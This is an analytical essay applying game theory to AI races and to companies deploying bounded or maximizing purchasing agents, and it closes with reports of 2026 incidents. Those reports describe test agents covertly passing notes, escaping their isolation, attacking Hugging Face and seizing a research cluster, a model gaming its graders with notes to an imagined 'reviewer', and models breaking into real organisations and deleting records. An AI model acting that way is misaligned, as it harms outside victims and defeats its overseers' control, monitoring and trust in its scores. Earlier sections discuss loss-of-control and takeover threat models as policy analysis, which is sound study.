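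At the harmony end, people need information more than a treaty. Grace compares this case to eating sand, which the whole world avoids because almost nobody would gain from it. In *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity* (2023), she added that the winner of an AI race may be the AI. Her *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026) makes the modest claim that going fast is not clearly good, even for someone who cares only about their own interests.

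### Why a state might not want to win

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) grant two assumptions made by advocates of an American race to superintelligence: that the first country to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, well-informed and concerned above all with their own survival. They argue that if both hold, the race is extremely dangerous even for the country winning it.

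To give a decisive advantage, a superintelligence would have to neutralise other countries' nuclear deterrents. Those countries would see the project as a threat to their existence and might attack its data centres and chip factories before the superintelligence was ready. Secrecy is unlikely to prevent an attack, because the project would be too large to hide. If spies could steal the system, other countries might not need to attack, but the project would lose its lead.

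A country that avoided war would still have to control the system it had built. Katzke and Futerman point out that a system able to defeat every army is a mortal threat to its own builder if it escapes control, though they do not estimate the chance of that happening. The system could outrun every rival only if its abilities grew extremely fast, which would leave little time to work out how to control it. Even if the country kept control, the few people in command of the system would have the same overwhelming advantage over their own courts, legislature and army, so a democracy that won the race might not remain one.

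They therefore call the race a trust dilemma, another name for the assurance game. In their example, R is 10, T is 2, P is 1 and S is 0, if we read the first number in each cell of their table as the column player's payoff.

The argument assumes that states want only to survive, so it needs very little danger to work. A state that only wants to be safe gets nothing from victory that it would not also get from mutual restraint, so any real risk of war, loss of control or a coup makes restraint the better choice. Katzke and Futerman accordingly hold that their analysis works even if states prefer restraint only mildly. A company, by contrast, uses an aggressive purchasing agent to make money and would gladly take orders away from a rival that posed no threat to it, so the danger of using the agent has to outweigh a profit that the company wants.

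A state that wants only safety may still race. In another of their examples, the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own system, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. It regards Chinese dominance as no better than loss of control, so it builds. It would have no reason to build if it were sure that China would not.

Katzke and Futerman think that states could resolve such doubts, because a superintelligence project would need huge data centres that other states can observe from a distance, and it would not yet be part of the ordinary economy. They draw on Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who argue that arms control works best when inspectors can easily tell a technology's military use from its civilian use, and when the technology is not spread throughout the armed forces and the economy. By the same criteria, Katzke and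 Futerman expect arms control for AI in general to fail.

An agreement on bounded agents looks more like an agreement on AI in general. A purchasing agent with a ceiling on its goal runs on the same servers as one without and sends much the same emails. An inspector who read its instructions would also learn the company's prices and suppliers.

### Doubts about the prize

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also arrive at an assurance game, but they do so by revising, argument by argument, the payoffs behind the case for racing.

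| Argument | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Racing raises the risk of catastrophe | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| The winner may not dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | On the boundary |
| Cooperation brings gains of its own | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 | Assurance game |

They ask readers to attend only to the order of the payoffs, and their warning about catastrophe doesn't change that order. Catastrophe lowers the payoff when both sides race, but a lone racer still gets 4, so each side still does better by racing. The game changes only when they lower the value of the prize and raise the value of cooperation. The dangers Katzke and Futerman describe also fall on a lone racer, which is enough to lower T below R. So a warning about a market full of maximizing agents gives a deployer no reason to keep the agreement. A deployer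 has such a reason only if its own maximizing agent would endanger it even when nobody else was running one.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give several reasons to doubt that the leading country would dominate the others. Domination may require a long lead, which is hard to keep when rivals can steal a model, train their own on its answers or sabotage the leader's data centres. If the lead comes from AI systems that rapidly improve their successors, those systems also make loss of control more likely, and no country dominates if control is lost.

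The point about imitation applies well to deployers. A company whose aggressive agent wins orders in March may face competitors with the same model and similar instructions by May. Its gain from breaking the agreement first, g, is then two months of extra profit, unless the agent has used that time to sign customers to long contracts.

The paper takes no position on whether a state should race against an opponent that is certain to race, but it notes that extinction may be much worse than a rival's domination, which would favour holding back even then. One of the models in Grace's essay also favours holding back. In that model, each side divides its effort between speed and safety, and half of one side's safety work also protects the other. The opponent puts everything into speed. An uncontrolled system has a 7 per cent chance of causing doom and another 7 per cent chance of locking in a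 mediocre future. A side that works only on safety gives up its even chance of finishing first, but it should still do so under these assumptions, because a rival's victory with some safety is better for it than its own victory with hardly any.

Grace doubts that the model is very good, but thinks it is better than the intuitions that lead people to race. The model's result depends on safety work that also benefits the rival. A company that caps its own purchasing agent does not make a competitor's agent safer. To do that, it would have to share something, such as tested software that limits what an agent can spend, and the competitor would have to be willing to install it.

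### How likely disaster must be

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an August 2026 post on the forum LessWrong by a philosophy teacher, gives a general rule for when the game changes. It is a reply to two writers who think a halt is unworkable. Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, wrote in 2024 that any arms-control arrangement would be extremely unstable because a state could break out of it too easily. Hunter Ash argued in 2026 that deterrence cannot work as it does for nuclear weapons. A country can own nuclear weapons without firing them, but those who fear superintelligence think that building a superintelligence is the same act as firing it, and the other side has no time to build its own in reply. Ash concluded that deterrence fails unless the probability of disaster is well above 50 per cent.

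In the post's model, W is the value of winning with a system that stays under control, L is the value of losing to such a system, and D is the value of disaster, a negative number. Whoever wins loses control with probability p. If nobody builds, nothing changes and both sides get 0. If both build, each has an even chance of winning. The payoffs are:

- R = 0
- T = (1 − p)W + pD
- S = (1 − p)L + pD
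- P = (1 − p)(W + L)/2 + pD

Restraint is an equilibrium if T is less than R, which means that (1 − p)W must be less than p|D|. Rearranging gives

p > W / (W + |D|).

P is greater than S at any risk short of certainty, because a disaster hits the side that held back just as hard as the side that built. With losing as bad as winning is good, as the post assumes, the game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma below the threshold and an assurance game above it. Setting W at 10, L at −10 and D at −90 puts the threshold at 10/100, or 10 per cent:

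| Probability of disaster | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 0 | −4.5 | −14 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 20% | −10 | 0 | −18 | −26 | Assurance game |

If disaster is 99 times as bad as winning is good, the threshold falls to 1 per cent. Ash's figure of 50 per cent is correct only if disaster is exactly as bad as winning is good. Grace's numbers fit the same formula, since a lone builder ends up with either 9 or −11, and 9/(9 + 11) is 45 per cent. The RAND condition of Abraham and colleagues is similar, but uses a shared cost instead of the expected loss from disaster.

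The loser's payoff, L, does not appear in the threshold, although fear of losing is the usual reason for racing. The threshold is for deciding whether to break the agreement when the rival keeps it. That rival is not building a maximizing agent, so there is no race to lose. A government may regard losing its sovereignty as worse than mutual destruction, a possibility raised in a commentary for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. It would still have no reason to build a maximizing agent if it completely trusted its rival to keep the agreement.

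L, the loss from losing, does affect how sure a player must be that its rival will keep the agreement. At a 20 per cent risk of disaster, a player with the table's payoffs should comply if it is at least 44 per cent sure that its rival will. If L is 50 instead of 10, it has to be at least 71 per cent sure. Ash's fear that a rival will build in secret is therefore a good reason to doubt that the parties would reach the equilibrium in which everyone complies, even where that equilibrium exists. The post acknowledges that verification and assurance are the hard part.

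### What winning is worth

The formula is easier to accept than its inputs, because nobody has measured the ratio of W to D. The post's author considers a ninefold ratio conservative, since disaster means permanent loss of human control and probably extinction. The author also notes that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have both put the probability of disaster at 10 per cent or more. But at exactly 10 per cent, a ninefold ratio makes T equal to R, so the lower end of these estimates is on the boundary between the two games.

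One reader of the post replied that some decision-makers may value winning far more than this. If a person expects superintelligence to end ageing, they may think that building it soon could let them live indefinitely. Grace had mentioned this motive in 2022. Suppose a 50-year-old executive counts only the years of her own life. A disaster would take the 40 years she has left, while winning would add 360 years that she would lose if there were a long pause. Her threshold is 360/(360 + 40), or 90 per cent, and she would break the agreement at any lower risk of disaster.

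The author answered that most decision-makers do not consider life extension, although heads of laboratories might. The reader expected decision-makers to consider it as soon as they took extinction seriously, because both ideas follow from taking superintelligence seriously.

Even with a purchasing agent, the person who decides how aggressively it may pursue savings can have different stakes from the company. A manager may collect a bonus on this year's savings and be working elsewhere by the time a supplier sues. For that manager, W is large and D is close to zero.

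Decision-makers also act on the risk they believe they face, even if they are wrong about it. *Why AGI is not like climate change*, an essay on a personal website, describes the race as a prisoner's dilemma as long as both players believe they can race and win, and as closer to a stag hunt once they believe a racer is likely to lose control. In a large group of deployers, those most confident in their agents will be the most tempted to break the agreement, whether or not their confidence is justified.

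### From extinction to a bounded loss

In the race models, a disaster wipes out the winner's prize and ruins the loser as well. Usually, after an accident with a purchasing agent, the company keeps what the agent had already earned, and a competitor that stayed with a bounded agent does not have to pay for the damage. Both differences affect the threshold.

Let H be the deployer's loss if an accident happens, and let p now be the extra probability of an accident within a year, compared with running a bounded agent. The deployer's expected own harm, h, is then p × H. Leaving shared harm aside, breaking the agreement alone is a bad bet when h exceeds g, which means

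p > g / H.

Suppose that a company with the only maximizing agent in its market earns an extra 100,000 euros a year, and that an accident costs it a million in fines, repairs and lost customers. The threshold is then 10 per cent, or 1 per cent if an accident costs ten million. But if an accident costs only 50,000 euros, no probability is high enough to deter the company, because it could have one every year and still gain 50,000. This cannot happen in the race model, where a disaster also destroys the prize, so the certainty of disaster is always enough to deter.

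The owners of a limited liability company cannot lose more than their stake. If that stake is 400,000 euros, an accident that costs a million costs them only 400,000, and creditors and victims bear the rest. This raises the owners' threshold from 10 to 25 per cent. Insurance that pays 80 per cent of the loss would raise it to 50 per cent, unless the insurer charges more for maximizing agents.

A small risk per task can still add up to more than the threshold over a year. An agent that causes one accident in every 400 orders may look safe to the staff who watch it, but if it places 50 orders a year, it has about a 12 per cent chance of causing at least one accident that year.

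The other difference shows up when the rival breaks the agreement. Suppose that a company loses 150,000 euros a year if it alone stays with a bounded agent. In thousands of euros, measured from what each company earns when both comply, the payoffs are:

| Extra probability of an accident | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 0 | −50 | −150 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 12% | −20 | 0 | −120 | −150 | Assurance game |
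| 20% | −100 | 0 | −200 | −150 | Harmony |

With these numbers, the companies are in an assurance game only when the risk is between 10 and 15 per cent. In the LessWrong model, the two sides are in an assurance game at any risk from the threshold almost up to certainty, because holding back does not protect a side from a disaster its rival causes. The post's author acknowledged in the comments that this result assumes only the winner's system can cause a disaster. If a loser's system can cause one too, a second builder adds to the danger, and when the risk is high each side does best to hold back whatever the other does.

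Deployers run their agents side by side, and each agent can fail separately, so their situation is closer to this second version. The danger to the deployer is a less straightforward reason for the agreement here than in the race to superintelligence, because a large enough danger makes the agreement unnecessary.

A deployer can also try a maximizing agent for three months and go back to a bounded one after the first serious accident, whereas a state that has lost control of a superintelligence cannot reverse its decision. This makes a trial more tempting, but it also lets companies correct their estimates of p. *Why AGI is not like climate change* points out that in the race to superintelligence, beliefs have to change through evidence and persuasion, while in a fishery the shrinking stock changes them automatically. Deployers are closer to the fishing crews in this respect, because they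 can see their own losses from accidents and, where the losses become public, those of their competitors.

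## Whether a danger that everyone shares restrains anyone

Suppose the first serious scandal over a purchasing agent would lead suppliers to close their ordering systems to all agents. Every deployer would lose, including those that had used only bounded agents. This danger gives a deployer a reason to keep the agreement if its own restraint makes the scandal less likely. But if a rival's maximizing agent is going to cause the scandal anyway, a deployer that holds back loses business and then has its agents shut out as well.

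Models of AI races disagree about which of these considerations is stronger. In one model, a larger shared disaster does not slow the race, while in another, a high enough risk of disaster rules out a permanent race. Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about what a player achieves by holding back.

### When only the risk-taker pays

The simplest case is a race in which nobody shares the danger. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) describes a population of AI developers who compete in pairs over many rounds. A player can follow safety precautions, which cost money, or ignore them and work v times as fast. The first to finish wins a large prize, and each round also brings a small benefit that the two divide in proportion to their speed. With probability p, a player that has ignored safety throughout loses everything it has earned. Players tend to copy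 those who earn more, so profitable behaviour spreads.

If the race is short, the prize dwarfs everything else. Two safe players share it. A safe player that meets an unsafe one gets almost nothing. Unsafe players reach the prize sooner, so their average earnings per round are v times as high if no setback occurs. With v at 1.5, and with 10 as what each of two safe players earns per round, T is 30(1 − p), P is 15(1 − p) and S is 0:

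| Risk of setback p | T | R | P | S | Game | Conduct that spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 24 | 10 | 12 | 0 | Deadlock | Unsafe |
| 50% | 15 | 10 | 7.5 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma | Unsafe |
| 70% | 9 | 10 | 4.5 | 0 | Assurance game | Unsafe |
| 90% | 3 | 10 | 1.5 | 0 | Assurance game | Safe |

Han and colleagues divide the range of risks into three zones. Below 1 − 1/v, which is 33 per cent here, the players do better if they all take the risk, because the early prize makes up for the setbacks. Above 1 − 1/(3v), or 78 per cent, they all do better by being safe, and safe conduct spreads without regulation. Between these two figures, the players face a dilemma because they would all do better by being safe, but unsafe conduct spreads. Han and colleagues would impose safety rules only in this middle zone.

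Their dilemma zone contains two different games. Up to a risk of 1 − 1/(2v), or 67 per cent, it is a prisoner's dilemma. From 67 to 78 per cent it is an assurance game in which players still tend to choose the unsafe option. At a risk of 70 per cent, a player who is equally likely to meet a safe or an unsafe rival averages 5 by being safe and 6.75 by being unsafe. The harm a player risks to itself can therefore be large enough to make mutual restraint stable but too small to lead players to it.

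Han and colleagues call risk-taking socially better when it raises the players' average payoff. Their calculation leaves out everyone outside the race, so it gives a regulator no reason to welcome aggressive purchasing agents that harm suppliers.

In a long race, players' payoffs come mostly from what they earn each round rather than from the final prize, which is closer to the situation of deployers. In the paper's main example, the market is worth 4 a round and precautions cost 1. If nobody ever detects unsafe conduct, taking the risk is better for both players up to a setback risk of 50 per cent. A one-off choice between always being safe and always being unsafe is then a prisoner's dilemma from 50 to 58 per cent, an assurance game from 58 to 70 per cent, and harmony above that. Above 70 per cent, a player does better by being safe even if its rival is unsafe, because it still sells something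 and the risk it avoids is large.

Han and colleagues also find that players can be too cautious in the long race. Some of their players start out safe and then copy the rival's last move. These players do well against unsafe ones once the risk of a setback exceeds 25 per cent, although unsafe conduct is better for the players jointly until the risk reaches 50 per cent. Han and colleagues would encourage risk-taking between those two levels. But their payoff formula leaves out the setback risk that a player takes on by copying unsafe moves. If that player faces the same risk as everyone else, the 25 per cent threshold rises to 50, and there is no longer a range in which players are too cautious.

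More competitors make the short race worse. With five players instead of two, the upper limit of the dilemma zone rises from 78 to 94 per cent, because it is more likely that at least one of them is unsafe and wins. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) models players who compete only with their neighbours in a network. This changes little if all players have the same number of neighbours, but if a few compete with very many others and most with only a few, unsafe conduct becomes much rarer at almost all levels of risk. A market with a few dominant deployers may therefore need less regulation than the basic model implies.

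In an appendix, Han and colleagues let the setback destroy the safe player's earnings as well. This changes none of the limits in the short race, because a safe player that has lost the prize has almost no earnings left to lose. In the long race, sharing the danger makes unsafe conduct more common, because a safe player no longer keeps its earnings when its reckless rival has an accident.

### When waiting protects nobody

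Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, builds a whole model around this loss of protection. Two states are close to completing AGI, and each can deploy its system or wait. The game ends when one of them deploys. That state, the leader, pays a cost I. With probability π the system works as intended and yields a prize V, of which the other state, the follower, receives a share f. Otherwise there is a disaster that costs each state D. The expected payoffs are:

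- Leader: (1 − f)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: fπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines. A state that chooses between leading and following looks only at the difference between them, so this loss cancels. It prefers to lead when

V > I / ((1 − 2f)π),

however bad the disaster would be.

Leading may still be a losing proposition. The leader's own payoff is positive only when

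V > (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − f)π).

Between these two values of V lies what Tan calls the suicide region, in which a state deploys at an expected loss because it expects to lose even more by following. Suppose that I is 10, D is 100, π is 0.8 and the follower gets nothing. The region then runs from 12.5 to 37.5. With a prize of 30, the leader's expected payoff is −6 and the follower's is −20. If D doubles, the lower limit stays at 12.5 and the upper limit rises to 62.5, so a worse disaster enlarges the region. (Tan's formula for its width subtracts the two limits in the wrong order, but this conclusion is correct.)

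Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where deterrence keeps the peace, so a side that does not strike first survives. The payoff from waiting is then about zero, so D no longer cancels, and a more destructive war requires a larger prize to justify a first strike.

The comparison between leader and follower leaves out the case in which neither state deploys. That outcome is worth 0, the same baseline against which Tan judges whether leading is profitable. If two states that both try to deploy are equally likely to come first, the model's payoffs can be set out like those of the other games:

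| Prize V | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −22 | 0 | −21 | −20 | Harmony |
| 30 | −6 | 0 | −13 | −20 | Assurance game |
| 50 | 10 | 0 | −5 | −20 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 70 | 26 | 0 | 3 | −20 | Deadlock |

The suicide region is exactly the range in which the two states are in an assurance game. If both waited, neither would gain by going first. They deploy only because each assumes the other will. A larger D widens this range and shrinks the range in which they face a prisoner's dilemma. Tan reads the algebra as a failure of deterrence, but it also implies that a worse disaster makes mutual restraint stable in more cases.

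Tan openly assumes that the race is under way and that the rival will accelerate. The RAND model of Abraham and colleagues, in which a large enough shared loss makes restraint stable, instead describes a choice made before the race begins. Tan expects a leader to wait if it can verify that its rival will be unable to deploy for a long time. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, also from May 2026, gives countries a simple choice between racing and pausing. In its model, pausing becomes a country's best response above a certain risk of catastrophe, and for some combinations of risk and technological lead the two countries face a trust game.

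*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also models a race that the racers expect to leave them worse off. Firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value, but only when the market is above a critical size.

### Warning shots and remedies

Tan expects that a market crash set off by a deployer's maximizing agent, told only to maximize trading returns, would do little to make competitors cooperate. The crash is one of Tan's examples of a warning shot, a limited disaster that some people hope would frighten competitors into cooperating. It would raise both sides' estimates of D, but D has no effect on the choice between leading and following.

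A warning shot might even speed up the race if each side trusts its own system more than its rival's. Suppose a state thinks its own system has an 80 per cent chance of working as intended and its rival's has a 70 per cent chance. The state then sees a greater risk of disaster in following than in leading, and the difference matters more as D grows. The smallest prize for which the state would deploy falls from 12.5 to 6.25 when D is 50, and to zero when D is 100.

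Tan's pessimism applies to states that already expect each other to deploy, but it is less convincing where they could still agree to wait. With a prize of 50, a warning shot that doubled D to 200 would lower T from 10 to −10, below R, which would stay at 0. This would turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which an agreement that would have collapsed before could hold.

Tan proposes two remedies. The first is private liability, which does not cancel because only the leader bears it. Before deploying, a state would place a deposit in escrow or in a catastrophe bond, and would forfeit the money if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. In the formula, the leader loses the deposit when its system fails. With the numbers above, a deposit equal to D raises the smallest prize for which a state deploys from 12.5 to 37.5, the prize at which leading broke even without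 a deposit. A deposit of 2D raises it to 62.5, where deployment starts to benefit the two states taken together. Tan recommends 2D because each state loses D in a disaster.

The formula does not quite match the proposal, under which a state that deploys without a certificate loses its deposit whether or not anything goes wrong. Because that loss is certain, the deposit can be much smaller, and here 40 would deter as well as 200. Tan accepts that nobody could deposit twice the cost of global ruin, and sees the remedy as best suited to disasters that people survive, which are the only ones most deployers have to consider.

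The second remedy is to share the prize, for example through a windfall clause requiring the winner to pay out part of its gains. In the example, the follower would need 40 per cent of the prize for the deployment point to reach 62.5. At 50 per cent, no prize would be large enough to make leading better than following. Tan recommends combining the remedies with verification. Verification alone could trigger a final sprint if the slower state saw that its rival was about to deploy.

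### When firms can pause and resume

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), the economists Fudenberg and Koh take up Dario Amodei's September 2026 call to slow AI development until safety research can catch up. They ask when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without government intervention.

Each firm chooses its speed of development at every moment, from 0 for a pause to 1 for a race. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's, where α is larger than β. Safety research advances at a constant speed k, less than 1. The firms face no danger as long as the more advanced one stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that point, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard, or chance of disaster per unit of time, may rise as the leader moves further ahead of safety research.

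Fudenberg and Koh study two patterns of behaviour. In the racing pattern, both firms always develop at full speed. In the pacing pattern, a firm that is behind catches up while the leader decides how long to race before waiting for it, and firms that are level keep pace with safety research. Which pattern is an equilibrium depends on the effective hazard λ, the constant hazard that would make racing worth as much as it is under the actual risks:

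- If λ is less than (1 − k)(α − β), only racing is an equilibrium.
- If λ is between (1 − k)(α − β) and (1 − k)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- If λ is greater than (1 − k)α, only pacing is an equilibrium.

Firms that race develop AI faster than safety research advances, by a margin of 1 − k. If both race, their profits grow faster by (1 − k)(α − β) than if both keep to the safe pace, and when the hazard is below the first cutoff, this extra growth is worth the danger for both. A firm that slows down while its rival races gives up more, because it loses the whole return on its own extra development, (1 − k)α. Slowing down alone is worthwhile only if the hazard is higher than that.

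In one of their examples α is 2, β is 1 and k is one half, which puts the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1. The effective hazard of 0.9 lies between them, so both patterns are equilibria. One firm has a small lead over its rival and is exactly level with safety research. Racing at once is worth 0.345 per unit of its current profit. Slowing down until the rival catches up is worth 0.370 if both then keep to the safe pace, but 0.340 if the rival goes on racing. The leader should slow down only if it expects the rival to keep to the safe pace once they are level, as in an assurance game.

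Below the first cutoff, the situation resembles deadlock, because both firms earn more when both race. Above the second cutoff, it resembles harmony. There is no prisoner's dilemma between the cutoffs, because each firm sees the other speed up and can respond immediately, so neither has time to profit from breaking an agreement alone.

Faster safety research favours pacing because firms give up less growth by keeping to the safe pace. If k rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 0.2 and 0.4. At a constant hazard of 0.45, this would change the only possible outcome from racing to pacing. Patience also favours pacing if the hazard grows as firms move further ahead of safety, because the worst dangers then come late in the race and patient firms give them more weight. If the hazard is constant, patience does not move the cutoffs.

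Pacing does not always start, even where it is an equilibrium. If safety research is far behind, the leader races forever, because waiting for the research to catch up would mean giving up too much growth while the danger continued.

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm's capabilities stay hidden for a fixed time before it deploys them. A firm that speeds up can now build a lead before its rival notices, and it keeps this lead even if the rival races from then on. In the middle range of hazards, pacing survives only if this lag is short enough. With the parameters above, a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard of 0.9, their formula gives a maximum lag of about 0.61, where 1 is the time a racing firm takes to add one unit of capability. At a hazard of 0.6, the maximum is only about 0.09. With a longer lag, both firms would still be better off if both paced, but each gains by secretly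 speeding up, so the prisoner's dilemma returns. Pacing can survive any lag when the hazard is above the second cutoff, and it cannot survive at all when the hazard is below the first.

### When one agent is enough

The illustrative deployer model can reconcile the results of Tan and of Fudenberg and Koh if one maximizing agent is enough to cause all of the shared harm, so that P includes s only once. With b = 10, g = 4, l = 5 and h = 1, they are:

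| Shared harm s | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 10 | 8 | 4 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 6 | 7 | 10 | 3 | −1 | Assurance game |
| 60 | −47 | 10 | −51 | −55 | Assurance game |

If its rival keeps the agreement, a deployer breaks it only when g is greater than h + s. If the rival has already broken it, the deployer suffers the shared harm s whatever it does, so it compares only l with h. P exceeds S by 4 in every row, however large s becomes.

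The first of these comparisons explains why mutual restraint can be stable, and Tan's cancellation result concerns the second. Shared danger can therefore hold an agreement together but cannot restart one that has failed. When s is 6 and both deployers have broken the agreement, one that returns to a bounded agent alone sees its payoff fall from 3 to −1. Both would get 10 if they returned together. Raising s to 60 makes the failure far worse but gives neither deployer a better reason to return first.

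In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm can sometimes limit the shared danger by pausing alone. Only the more advanced firm creates the danger, so when it pauses, the danger stops growing or falls until its rival catches up. A deployer cannot get the same effect by switching to a bounded agent while its rival's maximizing agent keeps running.

The same problem arises in ordinary security. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2003) studies firms, beginning with airlines, that can pay for protection against a risk that also depends on what other firms do. For a wide range of costs and risks, identical firms have two equilibria, one in which all invest and one in which none do. In some situations the incentive to invest approaches zero as the number of unprotected firms grows.

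Tan's remedies change l and h, the two terms that still matter after an agreement has failed. When s is 6, liability that adds 4.5 to h lowers P to −1.5, below S at −1, so a deployer would return to a bounded agent even if its rival did not. To have the same effect, sharing the winner's gains would have to cut l from 5 to below 1.

For many dangers, though, the assumption that a second agent adds no risk is too strong. Suppose each maximizing agent has an independent chance of causing the scandal that closes the suppliers' systems. Two agents are then more dangerous than one, even though the systems can close only once. If each agent has a 10 per cent chance of causing a loss of 60, the first adds an expected loss of 6 and the second adds 5.4. P is then −2.4, still below S, so a deployer has reason to hold back alone. If each has a 60 per cent chance of causing a loss of 10, the first again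 adds 6 but the second adds only 2.4. P is then 0.6, above S, and the assurance game returns. With these values of g, l and h, the change comes at a chance of one in three. In Tan's model the disaster term cancels at any probability, because the game ends before a second system can add to the risk. Deployers, however, run their agents side by side, so cancellation is a serious problem for them mainly when a single agent is likely to cause the shared harm or has already caused it.

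### Which assumptions fit deployers

In Tan's game, the first deployment settles everything. Deployers can mostly reverse their choices, so the game does not describe them. It fits better when acting aggressively for a short time has lasting effects, for instance if the agent ties the main customers to ten-year contracts.

Restraint becomes harder if a firm that stops cannot start again. Fudenberg and Koh assume that stopping is irreversible in an earlier model, *Racing to Ruin* (2026). When risk is high in that model, each firm wants to stop if and only if its rival does, and firms that cannot observe each other well end up in a war of attrition. A trade body should therefore avoid asking its members to dismantle what they would need to respond to a breach.

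*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* is the closest of the three main models to the choices deployers have, because its firms can pause and resume, but its account of danger fits deployers less well. In the model, the capability firms have built up remains dangerous during a pause until safety research catches up. A maximizing agent stops creating new risks when its deployer switches it off, so restraint is more effective than in the model. The model also counts only the most advanced firm's capability, whereas one deployer's aggressive agent does not stop other deployers' agents from doing harm. Finally, a disaster in the model ends all profits forever, while deployers usually survive a scandal and may win back their suppliers.

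The long race modelled by Han and colleagues is a better guide to harm that falls only on the company that caused it. That race has no decisive prize, and a safe player keeps earning while its rival takes risks.

The pausing model may fit deployers least well on visibility. In the model, deployment reveals what a firm has built, so the lag always ends. A company that runs a maximizing agent never has to reveal the agent's instructions, and its competitors may see only that it is paying less for chairs. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that developers could shorten the lag by letting an outside evaluator such as METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, follow their internal work. Deployers would need an evaluator that could read their agents' instructions and activity logs and report a breach before the extra profit from an undetected maximizing agent exceeded the cost of the contest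 that followed.

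## What agents have cost the deployers who ran them

On 4 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing overloaded one of the company's internal services until it stopped working. A week later, agents in the same kind of test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The outage counts directly as own harm (h), the term that can turn a prisoner's dilemma between deployers into an assurance game. The break-in counts only to the extent that OpenAI itself bore the harm.

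Most of the serious cases that came to light in 2026 happened while developers were testing or training their own models, often with the usual protections switched off. These developers were also deployers, but some of their losses, such as delayed training, would not affect a company that only uses agents for tasks like buying chairs.

### What OpenAI lost

In a test called ExploitGym, an agent has to break into a piece of software and bring back a hidden string as proof. Each agent worked on an isolated computer without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents that the company meant to keep apart began leaving each other notes in an internal store of software packages. The agents' heavy traffic brought the store down. OpenAI took it offline, repaired it and resumed testing on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found another way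 to exchange notes and a way onto the internet.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with Redwood Research, counted roughly 1,200 agents on this improvised message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, where they ran their own code on dozens of servers and copied four private code repositories. Other agents targeted OpenAI's own network and, by 19 July, had full administrator control of a research cluster.

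OpenAI had to rebuild that cluster, including its database and storage. On 25 July, according to a separate OpenAI technical report, it stopped all training and use of the research model that had led the attack. The disruption grew in August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold. OpenAI also extended its monitoring of agents, which uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the monitored agents do.

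OpenAI reports "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no figure. The runaway agents caused only part of the slowdown. In the same weeks, OpenAI also slowed down because it found signs that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, might be capable of critically dangerous cyberattacks.

The attack brought OpenAI no benefit to offset these costs, and it did not improve the agents' scores. Most of the agents already had the right flag, some for days, because it was easy to work out from public code. They believed that the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag, and METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check. Any competitive gain comes from the agents' persistence, the trait behind the attack. OpenAI calls models that can work persistently for long periods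 crucial for complex tasks, and a company that used less persistent agents to avoid all such incidents would give up some of that usefulness.

Anthropic had a smaller loss in February 2026 that harmed no one outside the company. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that a model in training had learned to get good scores from its automatic graders without doing the work, for instance by addressing notes to a "reviewer" nobody had mentioned. Anthropic discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier version. In April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month, and during the freeze it flagged more than 10 per cent of the tasks for faults such as rewards a model could get by cheating.

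In the same post, Anthropic describes moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. The move began in April, partly because Anthropic's newest model had become a target for well-resourced attackers, so it was not a cost of the breaches that the company disclosed in July. Another stated reason was the growing number of autonomous agents that Anthropic ran internally, so some of the expense does belong under h.

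### Losses that fell on outsiders

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that its Claude models had broken into three real organisations while looking for flags in fictional companies. The models' instructions stated that they had no internet access, but the connection was still open in an outside partner's test environment.

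Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, copying user data and deleting records. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems within an hour, and used login details from one of them to get into a security company's systems. An internal research model broke into a third organisation and stopped once it identified the target as real. A later search found a fourth incident, from January, that the first review had missed.

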